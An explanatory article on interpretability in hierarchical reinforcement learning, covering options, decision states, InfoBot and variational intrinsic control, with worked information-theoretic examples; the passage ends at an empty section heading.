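# Decision States and the Interpretability of Learned Options in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning

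## Options, stopping conditions and why learned options are hard to read

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from reward, a number it receives after each action. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the agent chooses among longer stretches of behaviour, called options or skills, and the chosen option supplies the individual actions until it stops. Leaving a room could be one option and picking up a cup another. A person trying to understand such an agent would like to follow which option it is pursuing as it acts. This is easy when a programmer wrote the options by hand, but usually hard when the agent discovered them itself. Since 2019, a small line of research has tried to make it easier by sorting the states the agent passes through into two kinds. A few are decision states, where the action depends strongly on which option the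 agent is pursuing. The rest are corridor states, where all or nearly all options lead to the same behaviour, so an observer loses little by skipping them.

At each time step, an agent walking through an office building is in some state (its location) and takes an action (one step north, south, east or west). The building's layout, perhaps along with chance, determines the next state. The agent also receives a reward, such as one point for reaching the printer and zero everywhere else. The agent's policy, its rule for acting, assigns a probability to each action in each state. Learning adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. The standard model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

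### One option, from choice to stop

Every choice in this model lasts a single step. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, extended it with the option, and their definition is still standard. An option has three parts. Its initiation set contains the states in which the agent may start it. Its policy, π, gives the probability of each action while the option runs. Its termination condition, β, gives the probability that the option stops when the agent reaches a given state. An option for opening a door might be available only where there is a door, have a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob, and stop once the door is open. The state in which a run stops is its end state. An ordinary action also counts as an option that always stops after one step.

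Sutton and colleagues used a grid of four rooms, with a hallway cell in each gap between neighbouring rooms. An intended move succeeds with probability 2/3, and otherwise the agent slips in one of the other three directions. There are eight options, two per room, each leading to one of the room's two hallways. Suppose the agent starts in the upper-left corner and has to reach the hallway cell on the far right. A high-level policy, which chooses among options, picks the one that leads to the hallway into the upper-right room. That option's policy then chooses each step along a shortest path. Inside the room β is 0, so the option continues even if the agent slips. In the hallway β is 1, so the option stops. The agent then takes the option for the far-right hallway and reaches its goal after only two high-level choices. Although these options were designed by hand, they can end in the wrong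 place: a slip could push the agent into the first room's other hallway, and the option would stop there too, because β is 1 everywhere outside the room.

Still, anyone can read this run. The options have names, and a reader without the names could work them out from the other parts of each option. If an option starts only in one room, heads for one door and stops outside the room, it is an option for leaving by that door.

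### What discovery takes away

Options that an agent discovers itself mostly lack these clues. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a long overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), describes a large family of methods in which options differ only by an identifier, often just an index. These methods reward the agent when a second network can identify the option from the states the agent reaches. This makes the options distinguishable but not necessarily easy to describe, because each option is defined only by what the agent learns to do when given its identifier.

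*Unsupervised Discovery of Decision States Through Intrinsic Control* began the work on decision states without reward, and it belongs to this family. In it, Modhe, Sharma and colleagues (2019) trained agents with 2 numbered options in one small grid and 32 in another. The second grid had fewer than 32 cells, so at least two options had to share their most frequent end state, and an observer could not have named each option after a different place.

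The starting and stopping rules don't help a reader interpret an option either. According to Klissarov and colleagues, most methods of this kind let every option start anywhere and stop it after a fixed number of steps. Modhe and colleagues, for example, used eight steps. The option then ends wherever the agent happens to be, so a reader can't infer its purpose from either rule and is left with its policy, which is a neural network. Methods that learn a stopping rule have a different problem. *The Termination Critic* (2019) reports that options from the option-critic, a well-known method of that type, tend to shrink to single actions late in training.

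Options may also overlap. Two options with different destinations may share most of the route, and an observer cannot tell which one is running until the routes diverge. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, still count entangled options and overlapping goals among the reasons hierarchical agents are hard to interpret. They add that knowing which option is active does not explain why the agent selected it.

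The evidence on how readable learned options are is uneven, and it comes largely from researchers inspecting their own options. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) trains an agent with two options in a simulated hopping task with blocks of ice on the ground. The agent uses one option to hop along the clear stretches and both to get over a block, and the paper describes their interpretability as obvious. *Iterative Option Discovery for Planning, by Planning* (2023) found the options from a single method fairly easy to read in one environment but "not very interpretable" in another, a maze where the agent reaches for buttons. From 1,000 random starting states, the maze options led to clearly different buttons, but only one option, which tended strongly to move upwards, had a pattern that the researchers could describe. The difficulty also seems to grow with the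 complexity of the body that the agent controls. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) reports that a leading unsupervised method fails to produce meaningful behaviour in bodies with many joints.

One remedy is to have a person or a language model supply the meaning of the skills. Emunds and colleagues give each skill its own reward function, which a language model can write from the game manual, so one skill in the submarine game Seaquest is designed for shooting enemies. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, have a labeller sort stretches of behaviour into categories such as running and jumping, and they reserve part of each skill's code for the category. In their experiments, a program did the labelling instead of a person. Earlier work also took this approach. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable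 Reinforcement Learning*, found 20 works on hierarchical policies that are relevant to explanation. Of these, 12 focus on interpretability, and several of the 12 achieve it by attaching symbolic labels or descriptions in ordinary language. These methods work only if someone can identify the behaviours worth naming, either beforehand or on seeing them.

### The corridor intuition

Modhe and colleagues did not name their options, and asked in which states it is worth telling them apart. In a corridor, for example, an agent can go forward or back whatever option it is pursuing, and they call distinguishing between options there "meaningless". At a crossroads, the agent has to turn one way or another, and the option determines which. They proposed to find states like the crossroads by penalising the agent for letting its option influence its actions, then looking for the states where the option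 still influences them. They hoped these states would show what each option does.

The corridor example works only if the agent has already entered from one end and every option takes it through to the other, since "forward or back" is itself a choice. Suppose the agent starts in the middle, and half its options lead to the east end and half to the west end. The option then determines the action there, so the middle of the corridor is a decision state. "Corridor state" therefore describes how the agent behaves in a cell, which depends on the set of options and where the agent starts as much as on the walls.

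### Stopping, differing and switching

Three questions about an agent are easy to confuse: where an option stops, where options differ, and where the agent switches options.

An option's termination condition determines where it stops, but finding where options differ requires comparing several of them in the same state. Sutton and colleagues mention in a footnote that an option for picking up an object and one for putting it down may call for different actions in the same intermediate state, and neither has to stop there. In the office, an agent going to the printer turns left at a junction where an agent going to the kitchen turns right, and each then walks straight on under the option it was already following. An option can also stop in a state where no two options differ, such as when it reaches an eight-step limit halfway along a corridor.

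Switching depends on how the agent uses its options. In the most common arrangement, call-and-return, the agent follows an option until that option stops, then chooses again. It may choose the same option, so a stop doesn't always lead to a switch. With interruption, the agent drops an option early whenever it expects more reward from choosing again than from carrying on. Sutton and colleagues tested this on a navigation task with seven options, each leading straight to a landmark. An agent that ran every option to its landmark needed 600 steps. With interruption it cut corners and needed 474, compared with 425 for the best possible route, and it changed options at places where none of them would have stopped by its own rule. Sutton and colleagues treat an interrupted option as a new option with a different stopping condition, β, which is convenient for their proof but makes stopping and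 switching harder to tell apart.

The 2019 workshop paper also blurs this distinction. Its introduction describes decision states as places where one switches from one mode of behaviour to another. In its experiments, however, the agent draws one option at the start of an episode and keeps it for all eight steps, so it cannot switch options during the episode, and every option stops at the same step. The paper therefore measures where options differ. A more flexible agent could stop or switch options in those same states, but that would have to be shown separately.

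### What a reader might want from an option

"Interpretable" can also mean several things. A person might be able to name the option after watching it ("it is going to the kitchen"). They might be able to predict its end state, even without a name for it. Or they might be able to identify the state where it commits, meaning where its behaviour diverges from what the other options would have done.

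Research on how people interpret the behaviour of robots and planners has terms close to the first two abilities. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) defines legibility by the probability an observer assigns to the agent's real goal after seeing its behaviour so far, and predictability by how well the observer can foresee the rest of that behaviour. In *Explicability?* (2018), legibility reduces doubt about the goal, while predictability reduces doubt about the plan when the goal is already known. Behaviour can therefore be legible without being predictable, as when an observer is sure that the agent is heading for the kitchen but does not know which staircase it will take.

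Decision states are most directly relevant to where an agent commits to an option, since they are by definition the states where behavior under different options can diverge. Modhe and colleagues also suggest that decision states help people name options or predict their end states, but they offer this as an intuition. They judged their maps by eye, and only user studies could test the claim.

### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

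To find decision states, a program must measure how strongly the action depends on the option. The measure comes from information theory and can be explained with coin tosses.

Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome. For an outcome X with probabilities p(x) it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

in bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.) A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none.

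Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Put two coins in a box, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time. Draw one blindly and toss it. To someone who does not know which coin it is, heads and tails are equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit. To someone who does know, it is 0.47 bits. The mutual information between coin and outcome is the difference, 0.53 bits. It works in both directions: seeing the toss tells an observer, on average, 0.53 bits about which coin it was.

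Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)].

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. From the 90% heads coin to a fair coin it is 0.53 bits, and in the opposite direction it is 0.74 bits. Because it depends on direction, it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The 0.53 bits appeared earlier as the mutual information between coin and outcome. The two values match because a coin drawn blindly from the box behaves like a fair coin, and the mutual information is the average divergence of the two coins from that blend.

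The same calculation works if the coins become two equally likely options, and heads and tails become left and right. The mutual information between option and action, or option information, is 0.53 bits at a junction where one option turns left 90% of the time and the other turns right 90% of the time. If one always turns left and the other always turns right, it is 1 bit. In a corridor where both go straight, it is 0. It is also 0 in an open hall where both move left or right with equal probability, so the hall is not a decision state, even though the agent's action there is unpredictable and has an entropy of 1 bit.

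Averaging the agent's behavior in a state over its options gives one form of what researchers call a default policy. A decision state is then a state where the individual options, on average, differ greatly from this default.

The same arithmetic limits what an observer can learn from an agent's actions. Identifying one of 32 equally likely options takes 5 bits. The agents in the 2019 paper had five actions (four moves and standing still), so a single action can carry at most 2.3 bits. Two actions allow only 25 combinations, so even an ideal observer who knew all 32 policies would need at least three steps to be certain which option was running. Steps through corridor states would add no information.

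## How much choice a state demands

To score a state, a program compares what each option does there with the default policy. Let p(ω|s) be the probability that the agent is pursuing option ω, given that it is in state s, and let π(a|s,ω) be the probability that it then takes action a. The default policy weights each option's behaviour by how likely that option is to be the one running:

π₀(a|s) = Σ_ω p(ω|s) π(a|s,ω).

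Each option has its own score in the state, the KL divergence from its policy to the default. Option information is the average of these scores:

I(Ω;A|s) = Σ_ω p(ω|s) D(π(·|s,ω) ‖ π₀(·|s)).

The left-hand side is the usual notation for the mutual information between the option Ω and the action A in state s, and a short calculation shows that the two sides agree. Each divergence contains the logarithm of π(a|s,ω)/π₀(a|s), which splits into log π(a|s,ω) minus log π₀(a|s). Averaging the first part over actions and options gives −H(A|s,Ω), where H(A|s,Ω) is the uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows the option. In the second part the options matter only through their weighted average, which is π₀ itself, so this part gives H(A|s), the uncertainty for someone who does not know the option. Adding the two gives

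I(Ω;A|s) = H(A|s) − H(A|s,Ω),

the same difference that measured how much knowing the coin tells about the toss.

Option information therefore can't exceed the uncertainty about the action, nor the uncertainty about which option is running.

### A maze with four ends

In a simple example, a corridor leads from a starting point to a junction with two arms. Each arm leads to another junction, which leads to two dead ends. The agent has one option for each of the four dead ends, picks among them with equal probability, and never takes a wrong turn. *DS-VIC* (Modhe, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2019), another paper from the group behind the first work on reward-free decision states, introduces the idea with a similar example of a robot and four goals.

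In the first corridor, all four options and the default policy walk forward, so every divergence is zero and so is the option information. At the first junction, two options always turn left and two always turn right, so the default policy turns each way half the time. Each option therefore diverges from the default by log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit, and the average is 1 bit. In the next corridor, the option information falls back to zero because both options that get there walk forward. At the second junction, those two options turn in different directions, so the default is again split evenly and the option information is 1 bit.

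Every run passes two junctions that require 1 bit each, for a total of 2 bits, the amount needed to identify one of four equally likely options. The agent's empowerment, the mutual information between the option chosen and the end state reached, is also 2 bits, because an observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about the option and has none left after seeing which dead end the agent reached.

The second junction scores 1 bit because the default there averages over only the two options that reach it. Suppose the program averaged over all four options instead, and the two that never reach the junction would turn back if the agent were placed there. The default would be a quarter left, a quarter right and half back. Each of the two options that do reach the junction would then score 2 bits, and the second junction would look twice as demanding as the first, although the agent faces the same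 kind of choice at both.

Option information summed over a run can exceed the empowerment, though Modhe and colleagues prove that it is never less. Suppose the two arms of a fork rejoin, the corridor then forks again, and the agent has only two options, one that turns left both times and one that turns right both times. Each fork scores 1 bit, for a total of 2 bits, even though the second turn can be predicted from the first. With only two options, the end state can carry at most 1 bit.

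An intersection doesn't guarantee a score above zero either. In another of their examples, the room on the left is full of lava, which would destroy the robot. None of the robot's goals can be there, so it turns right whatever its goal, and the intersection scores zero.

### Rare turns and random steps

Now suppose that ten equally likely options reach a junction, where nine turn left and one turns right. The default is 90% left. An option that turns left diverges from it by log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, and the option that turns right diverges by log₂(1/0.1), or 3.32 bits. The average is

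0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits.

A program that marked only states above half a bit as decision states would leave this junction out. Yet for the one option that turns right, this may be the most important state on the route. An observer who sees the right turn knows which of the ten options is running, so that option's own score here is 3.32 bits. The problem gets worse as the turn gets rarer. If one option in a hundred turns right, the average drops to 0.08 bits while the rare option's own score rises to 6.64. Averages can therefore hide the turn that sets an unusual option apart, and anyone who wants to understand that option should also look at its own scores.

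Random steps unrelated to the option add nothing to the score, as in the open hall. Many policies fall between that hall and a clean fork. If two equally likely options reach a fork and each takes its own side only 80% of the time, the action entropy is still 1 bit, but knowing the option leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the action, so the option information is just 0.28 bits. An agent early in training may score low at every junction because its options aren't reliable yet.

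Option information can also be higher than the task requires, because it measures how much the agent's actions actually depend on its option. In an open room with the destination to the north-east, going north and then east takes as many steps as going east and then north. By chance during training, one option may have learned to go north first and another to go east first. Option information is then positive in the middle of the room because their actions differ there, even though the task doesn't require them to differ.

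### The least an agent has to know

The older question is how much an agent's actions have to depend on its option. In *What do You Want to do Today?* (2010), van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv gave the agent a goal instead of an option. The goal G stays the same throughout a run, the policy depends on state and goal, and the formula for option information carries over with G in place of Ω. They defined relevant goal information as the least goal information the agent needs to reach a given level of performance. Their motive was biological: processing information takes energy (the retina of a resting blowfly accounts for 10% of the insect's energy consumption), so they assumed that organisms use no more information than they need.

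To find this minimum, they searched for the policy that makes

I(G;A|S) − β E[U]

as small as possible. I(G;A|S) is the goal information averaged over states, and E[U] is the expected future reward. The weight β has nothing to do with the termination condition that shares its letter. With a small β the agent economises on goal information, and with a very large one it performs as well as possible while still using no more than it needs. In the open room, such an agent would settle on one order, say north first, for every goal to the north-east, since varying the order would cost information and gain nothing.

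Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv tried this on a grid of six rooms, in which every empty cell was an equally likely goal and the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching it. The agent achieved nearly 90% of the best possible performance with half the goal information the best policy used. Van Dijk's doctoral thesis, *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour* (2013), gives figures for a grid with over 650 possible goal cells. Naming one of them takes 9.4 bits, but a policy that takes the shortest route to every goal needs an average of only 1.06 bits per step. The agent also kept to a lattice of favourite paths in line with the doorways, because a policy needs the least goal information when it behaves as similarly as possible for different goals.

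In the six-room grid, cells in the middle, where the goal may lie on any side, demanded more choice than cells at the edges, where it mostly lies in one direction. Doorways often demanded less choice than the cells next to them, because only two moves are useful in a doorway. The demand peaked locally in front of the doorways, sometimes several cells away, and most clearly where the routes between different doorways cross. By the time the agent reaches a doorway, it has usually committed to going through.

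### New information and subgoals

An agent in front of a door needs to know whether its goal is in the next room. Once through the door it can forget that question, but it now has to know where in the room the goal is. The amount of goal information may be similar in both places while the content has changed completely. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the information was new:

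I(G;A_t | A_0, …, A_{t−1}, s_t).

New goal information is the mutual information between the goal and the present action, given the present state and all earlier actions. In the maze whose arms rejoin, the second fork has 1 bit of goal information in total but no new information. In the six-room grid, two cells had nearly the same total, but the one in front of a doorway had clearly more new information. New information was highest at doorways and corners.

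Under one proposed definition, an agent has achieved a subgoal when its actions begin to depend on some part of the goal that they did not depend on before. Van Dijk and Polani (2011) applied this definition in *Grounding subgoals in information transitions*. They called the states where new goal information comes in transition states, and used them as subgoals to build a hierarchical policy out of options automatically. A measure of where behaviour diverges under different goals thus helped to decide how to divide that behaviour into options.

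In the thesis, van Dijk added a measure of old information, the part of the goal that mattered earlier in the run and no longer does. Both old and new information are high around doorways, since the agent stops needing one part of the goal information and starts needing another. At the crossings between doorways, the agent needs new information, but old information has no matching peak. Van Dijk counts both kinds of location as natural subgoals. They look rather different as places for an option to stop, though, because at a crossing the agent is only adding detail to a route it is already following, whereas at a doorway it has finished using some of the goal information.

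None of these scores shows what a choice is about. Van Dijk began to address this by compressing the goal into a variable with only a few possible values, using a calculation that grouped goals to keep the variable as useful as possible for choosing actions. With six values in the six-room grid, the groups largely followed the rooms. He then compared different numbers of groups by how fully they used the variable's capacity. In regular grids of four, six and nine rooms, the best number of groups was the number of rooms. In a lopsided grid of six rooms it was seven, because the calculation split one large room in two. A person could describe most of these groups as "the goal is in that room", which is closer to an explanation than a number of bits, although anyone could already see the rooms in the grid.

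Mutual information is symmetrical, so an agent whose actions depend as little as possible on its goal also reveals as little as possible about that goal. Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv described this as a goal-hiding strategy. An observer learns a lot about the goal from one step at a decision state, but little on the way there. An agent that drifted towards its destination earlier would let an observer guess the goal sooner, but its decision states would be less distinct.

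### InfoBot

The calculation behind relevant goal information works through every state and every goal of a known grid, which is impossible when the agent sees only a small part of a large world. Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *INFOBOT*, adapted the idea to neural networks that learn by trial and error. Their agent, InfoBot, receives a goal at the start of each episode, such as the location or direction of a rewarding state, and training maximises

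J = E[r] − β I(A;G|S),

where r is reward. The weight β now sits on the information, so a larger β makes the agent more economical. Because the mutual information is an average KL divergence, the same objective amounts to a charge at every step for departing from the default policy. The agent never actually follows that default, which serves only as a standard of comparison. Goyal and colleagues liken it to habit: a driver takes the familiar turn towards work without thinking, and needs to keep the destination in mind at that intersection only on the way to somewhere else. They call the states where the agent departs from its default decision states.

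The formula for the default policy weights each goal by its overall probability, p(g), instead of its probability given the state. The two probabilities are equal when being in a state gives no information about the goal. In other states, the penalty computed from this default can exceed the true mutual information, as it did at the second junction of the four-end maze when the default included options that never reach that junction.

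InfoBot's encoder takes in the state and the goal and produces a partly random code, Z. A decoder then chooses the action from the state and Z alone. Because the goal can affect the action only through Z, Z must carry at least as much information about the goal as the action does, and penalizing that information limits the goal's influence on the action. In practice the penalty is the code's divergence from a fixed normal distribution, which tends to overestimate the information. Where every goal calls for the same action, the encoder can avoid the penalty by producing the same distribution of codes for all of them. At a junction, where the correct turn depends on the goal, the encoder varies the distribution with the goal and incurs the penalty, provided that the reward for turning correctly outweighs it.

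Goyal and colleagues first tested whether this training helps an agent in larger worlds than those it has seen. They used MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where the agent sees only nearby cells. In one task, the agent starts in the middle of nine connected rooms and has to find an object in one of the outer rooms. After training with small rooms, InfoBot succeeded 81% of the time with larger rooms and 61% with even larger ones. A standard agent that also received the goal succeeded 56% and 36% of the time. InfoBot's network with β set to zero did worse than both, at 44% and 24%, so the gain came from the penalty rather than the two-part design. In a maze game modelled on Pac-Man, agents trained on a 6-by-6 maze were tested on an 11-by-11 one. InfoBot reached the goal 64% of the time and the best alternative 47%, averaged over three training runs.

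In another task the agent crosses a series of rooms to reach a square in the farthest one. After training on two rooms, InfoBot solved almost all mazes of ten small rooms, while the standard agent solved fewer than half. The researchers found that InfoBot had learned to follow the walls. This strategy suits an agent with a narrow view, but it hardly requires knowing the goal. Success on these mazes is therefore better evidence that a good default is valuable than that the agent found the right places to make decisions.

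A second set of experiments used the decision states directly. Goyal and colleagues froze the trained encoder, discarded the decoder, and trained a new agent in unfamiliar mazes with an extra reward for visiting states where the encoder's divergence was high:

bonus = β/√c(s) × D,

where D is that divergence for the agent's current goal and c(s) counts the visits to the state so far. Since D is the score for one goal and not the average over all of them, a turn that few goals require can still earn a large bonus when the agent has one of those goals. In mazes of three rooms the bonus brought no advantage: the new agent succeeded 90% of the time, against 95% for two common exploration methods, one that rewards rarely visited states and one that rewards surprise. In mazes of five rooms it succeeded 85% of the time, while the method based on surprise fell to 54% and the one based on visit counts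 to zero. The visit-count method uses the same formula without D, so the comparison between those two comes close to isolating what the decision states contribute.

These results bear on whether decision states help an agent learn. The paper has much less evidence on whether those states look like decisions to a person. In the Pac-Man maze, with the whole maze in view, Goyal and colleagues coloured each cell by the encoder's divergence. They reported that the agent used its goal, which in this experiment was the output of a planning module that simulated possible futures, only near the decision points. They judged the picture by eye, and a picture of one kind of maze doesn't show how often the colouring would match a person's idea of where the choices lie.

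### Where the goals come from

Someone has to supply the goals in all of this work. Van Dijk and his colleagues made every empty cell of the grid a goal, rewarded the agent for reaching it, and computed the policy from a map they already had. InfoBot doesn't need the map, but it needs the list of goals and a reward it can earn by acting, since only the reward can offset the penalty for using the goal.

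Which states count as decision states also depends on the choice of goals. If every goal in the six-room grid lay in the eastern rooms, an agent starting in the west would go the same way at first whatever its goal, and the crossings there could lose their peaks even though the walls hadn't moved. A decision state found this way is therefore relative to a designer's list of goals. This suits a delivery robot with a known set of addresses, but it is less helpful for an agent whose options nobody has named, because an observer has no list of what the agent might be pursuing. *DS-VIC* and its companion papers replace the list with options that the agent learns itself, without outside reward.

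## Finding decision states without reward

In the method of Modhe and colleagues, the agent receives a numbered option instead of a goal, and the number initially has no meaning. A program draws the option at random at the start of each episode, say option 3 of 4, and the agent keeps it until the episode ends. After the agent has acted for a fixed number of steps, a second network predicts which option it had from where it stopped. The agent receives more reward when this network assigns a higher probability to the correct option, so it learns to finish in different places under different options. The agent also receives a penalty at every step where the option influences its action, as InfoBot does for its goal. After training, the researchers map the states where that influence remains.

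The 2019 workshop paper introduced this procedure. DS-VIC, which the group later renamed IR-VIC, added a proof about the penalty and adapted the procedure to agents that see only part of their surroundings. "VIC" stands for variational intrinsic control, the method that supplies the reward.

### A reward for ending somewhere recognisable

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, wanted an agent to discover as many as possible of the things it can reliably bring about. They judge options by their end states. If option 1 always leads to the kitchen, and options 2 and 3 both always lead to the office, then the agent really has only two options. Empowerment captures this. With s₀ for the starting state and S_f for the end state, it is

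I(Ω;S_f|s₀) = H(Ω|s₀) − H(Ω|S_f,s₀).

If the three options are equally likely, an observer starts with 1.58 bits of uncertainty about which one is running. Seeing the agent in the kitchen removes all of it. Seeing the agent in the office, which happens in two runs out of three, leaves 1 bit. The empowerment is therefore 1.58 − 0.67 ≈ 0.92 bits. It would rise to 1 bit if the agent took option 1 half the time, because the two destinations would then be equally likely.

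To calculate this exactly, a program needs the probability of each option given the end state, p(ω|s₀,s_f). That requires knowing where every option leads, which is what the agent is still finding out. Gregor and colleagues therefore train a network, q(ω|s₀,s_f), to guess the option, and they put its guesses in place of the true probabilities:

I(Ω;S_f|s₀) ≥ E[log q(Ω|s₀,S_f) − log p(Ω|s₀)].

The right-hand side can't exceed the empowerment, because the empowerment minus the right-hand side is the average of log p(Ω|s₀,S_f) − log q(Ω|s₀,S_f), which is a KL divergence and so never negative. The two sides are equal once the network has learned the true probabilities, so that q equals p.

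The expression in square brackets is the reward the agent receives at the end of a run. Gregor and colleagues first tried it in a grid world with 30 equally likely options. If the network guessing the option gives the right one a probability of 1, the reward is log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. The reward is zero if the network spreads its guess evenly over all 30 options, and about −5 bits if it gives the right option a probability of only 0.001. After training, each option led to its own small area of the grid, even though the environment pushed the agent in a random direction on 20% of its steps.

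The options could cope with these pushes because their policies respond to the agent's current state. Earlier work on empowerment had mostly considered fixed sequences of actions. In a noisy four-room grid with runs of 25 steps, Gregor and colleagues found that responsive policies could reach the equivalent of 45.9 distinguishable end states, while fixed sequences could reach only 4.7. The idea of a decision state also applies only to responsive policies, because an agent committed to a fixed sequence makes no further decisions.

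The reward is hard to train on because it comes from a network that is still learning. When Gregor and colleagues replaced simple linear functions with neural networks, training failed unless they alternated between holding the reward fixed while the policy learned and holding the policy fixed while the guessing network learned. The reward also discourages exploration. When the agent reaches a new place, the guessing network has not been trained on runs that end there, so it probably guesses wrong. The agent then gets a low reward for a discovery that could increase its empowerment.

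### The charge for using an option

To this reward, Modhe and colleagues add the charge. Their agent maximises

J = E[log q(Ω|S₀,S_f) − log p(Ω)] − β Σ_t I(Ω;A_t|S_t,S₀),

where A_t and S_t are the action and state at step t, and p(Ω) gives every option the same probability. This is close to InfoBot's objective, with an option in place of the goal and the guessing network in place of outside reward.

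As in InfoBot, an encoder, e(z|s,ω), turns the state and the option into a code Z, and the policy sees only the state and the code. What the program actually maximises is

E[log q(Ω|S₀,S_f) − log p(Ω) − β Σ_t log(e(Z_t|S_t,Ω)/m(Z_t)) − α Σ_t log π(A_t|S_t,Z_t)],

where m is a fixed normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The part weighted by β is an estimate of the option information. The part weighted by α rewards the agent for keeping its actions somewhat random. Modhe and colleagues set α to 0.001 and found training difficult without it, because the policy settled on fixed actions and the agent learned no options.

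Suppose a corridor leads to a fork and the agent has two options. If the agent ignores them, the guessing network does no better than chance, so the agent gains nothing and incurs no penalty. If it turns left under one option and right under the other, it gains 1 bit for the end state and incurs a penalty of β bits at the fork, which is a net gain whenever β is below 1.

### Why option information bounds empowerment

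The proof in DS-VIC works backwards from the end of the run. The end state depends on the option only through the state just before it and the action taken there. No further step can add information about the option, so

I(Ω;S_f|S₀) ≤ I(Ω;S_{f−1},A_{f−1}|S₀).

The state and the action together reveal what the state reveals on its own, plus what the action adds for someone who already knows the state:

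I(Ω;S_{f−1},A_{f−1}|S₀) = I(Ω;S_{f−1}|S₀) + I(Ω;A_{f−1}|S_{f−1},S₀).

The last term is the option information at the final step. The term before it has the same form as the empowerment, one step earlier, so the same argument applies to it. Repeating this back to the start leaves only I(Ω;S₀|S₀), which is zero because the program draws the option without regard to the starting state. Adding up the steps gives

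I(Ω;S_f|S₀) ≤ Σ_t I(Ω;A_t|S_t,S₀).

The two sides differ by the information about the option that is lost along the way. Suppose two options leave a room by different doors and both finish at the printer. Choosing a door uses 1 bit of information about the option. The agent's position reveals its option while it is walking, but the routes merge at the printer, so an observer who sees only the end state can't tell which option it followed. The summed option information is therefore 1 bit and the empowerment is zero. This agent scores −β, which is worse than ignoring the option, so training should teach it to use the same door every time. A random push can also lose information if it moves the agent to a place where another option could equally have taken it.

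Gregor and colleagues have a second algorithm, without numbered options, that would not count the choice of door. At each step, one network predicts the action from the past alone, and another predicts it from the past and the end state. The algorithm rewards the agent according to how much better the second prediction is. Since both doors lead to the printer, knowing the end state doesn't help to predict the door, and the difference is zero on average. They used this quantity for training and did not map it, but it would be a natural score for identifying only the choices that affect the outcome.

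Even without any loss, the objective does not always determine where the agent decides. Suppose the corridor before the fork is two cells wide. The agent can behave identically under both options until the fork and then turn, or it can move into the left lane under one option and the right lane under the other at the first step, and later turn according to its lane. Choosing a lane early incurs a 1-bit penalty at the start and none at the fork, because only one option ever reaches the fork in each lane. Both behaviors have a total penalty of 1 bit and a gain of 1 bit. The agent has to wait until the fork only if the corridor is one cell wide.

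The bound also limits how large β can usefully be. The summed option information is never less than the empowerment, so when β is 1 or more, the penalty is at least as large as the empowerment and no agent can score above zero. An agent would score zero just by ignoring its option. Modhe and colleagues mostly used far smaller values, such as 0.01 and 0.001.

They interpret the whole objective as maximising VIC's lower bound on empowerment while keeping the upper bound below a limit that β sets indirectly. With a limit of 1 bit, for example, the agent could reliably distinguish at most two equally likely end states, however many options it had. They suggest that such a limit might lead to more abstract options, each covering a range of end states, but they do not test this.

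### An upper bound with a gap

The program can't easily compute option information during training, so it charges for the encoder's code instead. In a state s, the average charge before weighting by β is

C(s) = E[log e(Z|s,Ω) − log m(Z)].

To see how this relates to option information, let ē(z|s) be the encoder's distribution of codes averaged over the options that reach s. The logarithm of e/m is the logarithm of e/ē plus the logarithm of ē/m. Averaging both gives

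C(s) = I(Ω;Z|s) + D(ē(·|s) ‖ m).

The divergence D measures how far the average code lies from the fixed normal distribution, and it can't be negative. As in InfoBot, the action can't carry more information about the option than the code does. Therefore

I(Ω;A|s) ≤ I(Ω;Z|s) ≤ C(s).

The penalty is an upper bound on the information the code carries about the option. The workshop paper reverses the second inequality and calls the penalty a lower bound, while DS-VIC states the inequality correctly in the main text but reverses it in the appendix. The error doesn't affect training, because reducing an upper bound is a sensible way to reduce the quantity it bounds, but it does affect how the maps should be read. Both papers identify decision states by high values, which would prove that the code carries a lot of information about the option only if the penalty were a lower bound. Because it is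 an upper bound, only low values prove anything, namely that the options behave much alike in those states.

Suppose the encoder produces a code with mean 2 and variance 1 for every option in some corridor. The option information is then zero, but the divergence of this distribution from the fixed one is 2²/2, so the corridor scores 2 nats. At a fork, the code has mean 1 under one option and mean −1 under the other, both with variance 1. The fork scores 0.5 nats, of which about 0.34 are information about the option. On a map of these scores, the corridor would look four times as important as the fork.

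Training discourages this because the penalty covers all of C, including the part that reveals nothing, so a fully trained encoder would return the corridor's code to mean 0. But the penalty is weak when β is small. At a β of 0.001, the useless shift subtracts 0.002 nats per step from the objective, while a confident correct guess among 32 options adds 3.5. The encoder also gets little training in rarely visited states.

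With a few dozen options, the gap is fairly easy to check after training. One way is to average the encoder's codes over the options that reach a state and measure each option against that average instead of the fixed distribution. Another is to estimate each option's action probabilities by sampling and compute I(Ω;A|s) from its definition, without using the codes. Modhe and colleagues mention that the reference distribution could also be learned, but a single reference for all states would still leave a gap in most of them.

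### Options that leak through memory

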